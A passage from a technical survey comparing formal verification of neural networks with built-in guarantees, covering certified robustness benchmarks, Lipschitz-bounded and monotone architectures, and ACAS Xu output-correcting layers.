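Suppose training can only scale the running example's output by a factor w, so its maximum on the square is 2w. The limit is again 1.8. The verifier returns the counterexample (1, 0), and training adds a penalty equal to the squared excess over 1.8 at that point. If each round halves the excess, the maximum goes from 2 to 1.9, 1.85, 1.825 and so on. It never reaches 1.8, so the verifier finds a counterexample every time.

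The data can also pull the other way. If a training example says that f(1, 0) should be 2, and the penalty has k times the weight of the squared error on that example, the best compromise is an output of

(2 + 1.8k)/(1 + k).

This is above 1.8 for every k. Penalising any excess over a stricter limit, such as 1.7, solves the problem here once k is at least 2. In a larger network, correcting the output at one point can raise it above the limit elsewhere. The verifier may also time out, leaving the loop with neither a proof nor a new counterexample.

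Adversarial training is a fast version of this loop that uses an attack instead of the verifier to find new bad inputs at every step. The CTBench results show that after such training, both attacks and proofs can fail on most images.

### Which guarantees survive further training?

A further update to the network can invalidate any guarantee in this section. The bound f ≤ 2.5, proved for the running example, becomes false if a training step raises both output weights to 1.3, because the maximum is then 2.6. Certified training may make the next proof easy, but someone still has to rerun the verifier. A repair can also fail after an update because its linear program used the old weights, and a patch can fail because it corrects a formula that the updated network may no longer compute.

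The guarantee from a cap of the form min(f, b + K·d(x)) still holds when the weights of f change, because its proof doesn't depend on them. POLICE also keeps its guarantee, as long as it recomputes the bias shifts after each update.

A verifier can partly close this gap by proving a statement about a range of weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) uses interval arithmetic on the weights to bound the loss for every network whose weights lie in a given box. In the running example, f is at most 2.5 as long as both output weights stay between 0.75 and 1.25 and the other weights do not change. Only updates outside these limits need a new proof.

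## What do the two routes cost when they aim at the same property?

Researchers have tried both routes for local robustness, monotonicity and the ACAS Xu safety rules. The results mostly come from separate papers that used different networks and training data, and sometimes different distance measures, so the figures are only partly comparable.

### Local robustness with a verifier

The 2026 contest's set of hard classifiers from certified training shows how much computation verification takes when networks are already trained for the property being verified. Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP, which mixes an adversarial loss with an interval loss. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the results from Ladner and colleagues. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

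| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven wide layers | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven wide layers | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
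| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven wide layers | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the verifier proves the wide network correct and robust on almost six percentage points fewer images than the narrower one, but timeouts leave some images undecided for both. The narrower network is correct and robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of the images, and the wide one on between 60.28% and 74.61%, so either could be the more robust. The ranges overlap in the other two pairs as well. Since the wide network also has the higher standard accuracy, it may be better on both measures, but the verifier is too slow to prove it.

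Verification timed out 2,994 times across the six networks. At 1,000 seconds each, these runs took about 830 hours, or five weeks on a single machine, without proving or disproving the property. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can finish the proofs in a reasonable time.

Verification times out much less often on the networks trained for 8/255 than on those trained for 2/255, but their standard accuracy is about 26 points lower. In the CTBench comparison, a seven-layer network with ordinary training reached 91.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of Kaulen's seven-layer networks is about 8 points lower than that at 2/255 and 34 points lower at 8/255.

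A guarantee for a new photograph requires another run of the verifier, possibly for many minutes.

### Local robustness from a Lipschitz limit

A network with a built-in Lipschitz limit needs only one run per image. Two recent designs are BRONet, from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, and LipNeXt, from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. Both use orthogonal weight matrices and measure changes by Euclidean distance. If the vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L, a change of length r can reduce the correct class's lead m by at most √2·L·r, so the certified distance is

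m/(√2·L).

With L = 1, a lead of 0.4 certifies a distance of 0.28, or about 72/255. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three Euclidean distances. Some of the networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Standard accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
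| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The synthetic images matter more than the choice between the two designs. They raise BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 points, while the two designs differ by at most 3.4 points at similar size. Without the synthetic images, making LipNeXt four times as large improves standard accuracy but lowers certified accuracy at the two larger distances. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset.

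Some of the accuracy loss comes from the Lipschitz limit itself. Lai and colleagues argue that a network whose output can change only slowly cannot give every training example a large lead. Their loss function therefore puts less weight on examples that already have one. On ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs in 1,000 classes, this change alone raised an earlier network's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 16.9% to 18.7%.

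### Why 36/255 is not larger than 2/255

LipNeXt's 73.2% at 36/255 is not directly comparable to the 66.04% that Kaulen's network reached at 2/255, because the Lipschitz certificates apply to a ball and Kaulen's region is a box. In the box, every number in the image can change by up to 2/255 at once. A ball of radius 36/255 allows one number to change by 36/255 if the others stay fixed, but if all 3,072 change equally, each can change by only 0.65/255.

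A corner of Kaulen's box is much further from the centre than 2/255. Its Euclidean distance is

√3072 × 2/255 ≈ 111/255,

so a ball must have at least this radius to cover the box. Certified accuracy can only fall as the distance grows, which means that none of the networks in the second table can certify more images on the box this way than it certifies at 108/255. The best figures there are 45.9% without synthetic images and 55.8% with them, both well below 66.04%. In the other direction, a proof for the box covers a ball of radius only 2/255. Each kind of network does badly when judged by the other's measure, which is unsurprising, since nobody trained it for that measure.

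ℓ∞-distance networks, whose neurons output the largest difference between their inputs and a vector of trainable numbers, make a fairer comparison possible because their certificates apply to boxes. Zhang and others reported in 2022 that better training had raised the certified accuracy of such networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%. Kaulen's seven-layer network could reach at most 36.83% at this distance, even if every timeout concealed a robust image. At 8/255, then, a built-in limit has produced the higher certified accuracy, although the networks differ in much more than how they obtain their proofs.

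### Size, training time and rounding

Lipschitz limits have scaled to larger networks than verifiers have. The biggest LipNeXt has about 2 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as VGG16, the largest image classifier in the 2026 contest. On ImageNet it has 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. A second version, trained for a Euclidean distance of 1, has 41.0% standard and 22.4% certified accuracy. Ordinary classifiers exceed 80% standard accuracy on this dataset, so the guarantee still comes with a large loss of standard accuracy. A BRONet with 86 million parameters and synthetic images had already certified 40.7% at 36/255, so size helps less than the LipNeXt results alone would imply.

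Training takes a manageable amount of compute by current standards. One pass through ImageNet with the largest LipNeXt takes the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. Earlier designs were slower because they recomputed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers at every step. LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrix directly, using a short approximation to the matrix exponential that is accurate when the steps are small.

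The approximation introduces small errors, and after many steps the matrices would no longer be orthogonal, so LipNeXt replaces each one with the nearest orthogonal matrix after every pass through the data. Lai and colleagues warn of similar problems in two older methods. One cuts off an infinite series and can produce layers that exceed the intended limit, while the other can lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic. The certificate is valid only if the final matrices satisfy the limit, so it makes sense to compute their norms after training, which takes far less work than verifying thousands of images.

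A failed Lipschitz certificate also gives less information than a negative result from a complete verifier. If the lead is too small to certify the required distance, the classifier may still be robust within that distance.

### Training and verifying a monotone network

Regulation in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of medicine requires that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). This requirement covers all possible applicants or patients, so proving it for a small box of inputs around one of them is not enough.

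Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, take the verification route in a loop.

1. Train an ordinary ReLU network with a penalty for slopes of the wrong sign. The penalty uses 1,024 random inputs, drawn afresh at each training step.
2. Use a mixed-integer program to find the lowest slope anywhere in the input box.
3. If this slope is at least zero, the network is monotone. Otherwise, multiply the weight of the penalty by ten and train again.

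The mixed-integer program doesn't need two copies of the network. With one hidden layer, the output is a sum of terms aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), and its slope in input k is

the sum of aᵢ·wᵢₖ·sᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. In the running example, the slope in x1 is s1 + s2, which cannot be negative. The slope in x2 is s1 − s2, which equals −1 where only the second ReLU is on, so the program would report that f is not monotone in x2.

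With the original penalty, the lowest slope always ended up slightly below zero, so Liu and colleagues had to add a small constant to the penalty. In the running example, training on counterexamples needed a stricter limit for the same reason.

Verification took less than four seconds for a network with 100 neurons in its first layer, on a computer with 48 cores. Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical with too many on-off variables, for instance 1,000. For deeper networks, they therefore divide the layers into blocks of two, train every block to be monotone and verify each block separately. If every block is monotone, the whole network is too, but a network can be monotone even if its blocks are not. For example, if two successive blocks each compute −x, the whole network computes x, which is monotone, but both blocks fail the test. So for deep networks, the method speeds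 up verification but restricts what the network can learn, much as building monotonicity into the architecture does.

It still allows networks that requiring nonnegative weights would rule out. In one trained network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from the monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights, so checking the signs of the weights could not have shown that the network was monotone.

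*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that checking monotonicity has the same worst-case complexity as certifying robustness, so the same solvers can do both. In practice, monotonicity is usually harder to check because the check must cover the whole input box. Sartor and colleagues warn that such certification can require a prohibitive amount of computation, which is one reason they prefer to build monotonicity into the network.

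### How accurate are the monotone networks?

Liu and colleagues tested their method on four datasets. COMPAS contains the criminal records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida, and the network predicts whether each will commit another crime within two years. The predicted risk must not fall when any of four counts of earlier offences rises. The Loan Defaulter data contain about half a million loans, with five monotone inputs such as income and credit score. Chest X-ray combines an image with four numbers, two of which must have a monotone effect. Blog Feedback predicts the number of comments on a blog post from 276 inputs, eight of them monotone.

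Six years later, *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared its own design, MKAN, with other monotone architectures on the same datasets. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. MKAN makes every curve increase, whatever its parameter values. Some of the smooth min-max results below come from a smaller variant.

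| Method | Source | COMPAS accuracy | Loan accuracy | Chest X-ray accuracy | Blog error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative weights | Liu and colleagues | 67.3% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 0.168 |
| Min-max network | Liu and colleagues | 67.8% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 0.163 |
| Deep lattice network | Liu and colleagues | 67.9% | 65.1% | 65.4% | 0.161 |
| Train, verify, retrain | Liu and colleagues | 68.8% | 65.2% | 66.3% | 0.158 |
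| Smooth min-max network | Krasnov and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.5% | 70.1% | 0.154 |
| MKAN | Krasnov and colleagues | 69.6% | 65.5% | 68.7% | 0.154 |

In 2020, verifying an ordinary network gave better results than any of the built-in designs. Nonnegative weights restrict a ReLU network to convex functions, which helps explain their weak results. By 2026, the built-in designs had results at least as good as those of the verified networks on all four datasets.

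This does not prove that they are more accurate. Liu and colleagues averaged three runs, while Krasnov and colleagues used 21 different train-test splits. On COMPAS, the difference between 68.8% and 69.6% is about ten people in Liu and colleagues' test set of 1,235, and chance could produce a larger difference. The gap on Chest X-ray is wider, but that test set is also small.

Tuning probably explains part of the change. Liu and colleagues wrote that min-max networks do not work well in practice. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) tested strictly monotone methods on six datasets, including three of these four, and found that min-max networks and their smooth successor were among the effective methods. So a built-in guarantee of monotonicity no longer seems to reduce accuracy compared with a verified one, at least on problems of this size.

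Building in a correct property can even improve accuracy. Krasnov and colleagues generated random monotone polynomials and trained networks to reproduce them. With four inputs, an unrestricted Kolmogorov–Arnold network overfitted the training data and had a median squared error of 105, compared with 0.01 for MKAN. The experiment favoured MKAN because the target functions were monotone by design, and an ordinary ReLU network might not have done as badly as the unrestricted network.

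Monotonicity can also make a network larger. Krasnov and colleagues consider networks that turn an input into a list of features, which a second method then uses to produce an answer. They prove that monotone features can preserve the same groups of similar inputs with at most twice as many features. They split each feature into an increasing part and a decreasing part, and store the decreasing part with its sign reversed. In the running example, f = (f + x2) − x2, where both f + x2 and x2 are monotone in both inputs. But subtracting x2 from f + x2 gives back f, which is not monotone, so the result applies to the features and not to the final answer.

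### Monotonicity in ACAS Xu

All 50 monotonicity properties of ACAS Xu networks in the 2026 contest were false, so ordinary training had not produced any of them. Verifiers can detect such failures, but removing them would require retraining or replacing the networks.

A monotone architecture would have excluded these violations, but that would be an improvement only if the correct advice is monotone in those inputs. The contest organisers had not received a description of the benchmark, so the results don't show whether the original lookup table violates the same properties. If it does, a monotone network could not reproduce it accurately.

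### Reordering the answers at run time

An alternative to proving that a network meets the original ACAS Xu safety rules is to correct its scores during use. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes a final layer that enforces safe-ordering constraints, which require a certain order among the class scores whenever the input meets a stated condition.

Suppose the intruder is directly ahead, so the advice must not be "clear of conflict". The network's scores, of which the lowest determines the advice, are:

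| Advice | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weak left | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weak right | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Strong right | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Swapping the two lowest scores satisfies the rule and changes the advice to "weak left", the network's second choice. The paper reports that the layer adds less than a millisecond per run, even for networks with millions of parameters. The layer's computation depends on the rules and the number of classes, not on the size of the network before it.

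The best verifiers now solve every ACAS Xu safety problem in the contest, so avoiding a proof saves little time. The routes differ more when the network violates the property, as it does in about a quarter of those problems. The verification route then requires repairing the network or training it further and running the verifier again, whereas the layer corrects violations of ordering rules as they occur.

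The ordering layer can't enforce every rule. The ACAS Xu property that keeps the score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed number needs a cap, because it limits the score's value rather than its rank. The sequence of the two corrections also matters, because an ordering layer placed after the cap could give "clear of conflict" another class's higher score, which may exceed the limit.

### What reordering does to accuracy

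If the correct answers always obey the rules, reordering doesn't have to make any correct answer wrong. A first choice that breaks a rule was already wrong. When the network's first choice is correct, some allowed order keeps it first, and the layer can choose such an order.

The replacement may be wrong too. In the example above, the correct advice could be "strong right", which the network ranked last. The corrected output satisfies the rule but might still lead to a collision. A verifier would have found this kind of input before deployment, and the engineers could have compared it with the lookup table. With the layer in place, they should at least record how often it changes the output, because frequent corrections suggest that the network has learned the wrong function.

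The effect also depends on whether the rule is sensible. For example, the developers accepted that 35 networks broke the rule against giving "clear of conflict" the worst score. Swapping the worst and second-worst of the five scores would satisfy the rule without changing the advice, so it would do no harm but would not make the aircraft safer.

### When rules conflict

One rule requires "strong right" when an intruder approaches from the left, and another forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. The original set applies them to different networks. If an engineer applied both to the same network, no order of the scores could satisfy them when both conditions held.

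A program can detect such a conflict by drawing an arrow from one class to another whenever the first must have the lower score. If the arrows form a loop, no order of the scores satisfies the rules. If a rule allows alternatives, as "some other advice must have a lower score" does, the program has to try them. When rules conflict, the layer must either break one or give no answer, and engineers need to design the rest of the system to handle that case. Since the ACAS Xu conditions are ranges of positions and speeds, engineers can also check before deployment whether the conditions of two contradictory rules overlap.

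Conflicting rules are no easier to handle with a verifier. Every network violates at least one of them, so the verifier can find a counterexample after each round of retraining. The engineers may blame the training and keep changing it, although retraining cannot resolve the conflict.

### The costs side by side

The table includes POLICE, which makes a network affine on a chosen region. The accuracy figures are for CIFAR-10. For comparison, an ordinary seven-layer network reaches 91.27%.

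| Route | Properties | When the cost falls due | Effect on accuracy | After retraining | After a change in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify an ordinary network | Linear inequalities on outputs over a region, or between several runs | After training, for every region; the verifier may time out | None, because the weights stay the same | Run the verifier again | Run the verifier again; a counterexample may force a repair |
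| Train for the proof, then verify | Mainly local robustness and monotonicity | During and after training | About 8 points lower at 2/255 and 34 at 8/255 | Run the verifier again | Run the verifier again, and retrain if the proof fails |
| POLICE | Affine behaviour on one region, which makes output limits easy to check | At every training step, which takes 1.4 to 6.6 times as long | No curves or bends inside the region | Recompute the bias shifts and check any output limits again | A new limit needs a new check; a new region needs new shifts and usually retraining |
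| Monotone architecture | Monotonicity in chosen inputs, everywhere | During design and training | No visible loss compared with verified networks on four datasets | The guarantee still holds | Change the architecture and retrain |
| Lipschitz-bounded architecture | Limited sensitivity everywhere, and a certified distance for each input | During training, plus one run per certificate | About 6 to 10 points lower without synthetic images | The limit still holds, but the certified distances change | A new distance needs only a comparison; a new measure of distance usually needs a new network |
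| Ordering layer or output cap | Order of the scores, or limits on their values | A little at every run | Need not fall if the correct answers obey the rules | The guarantee still holds | Edit the layer and check for conflicts; retraining is optional |
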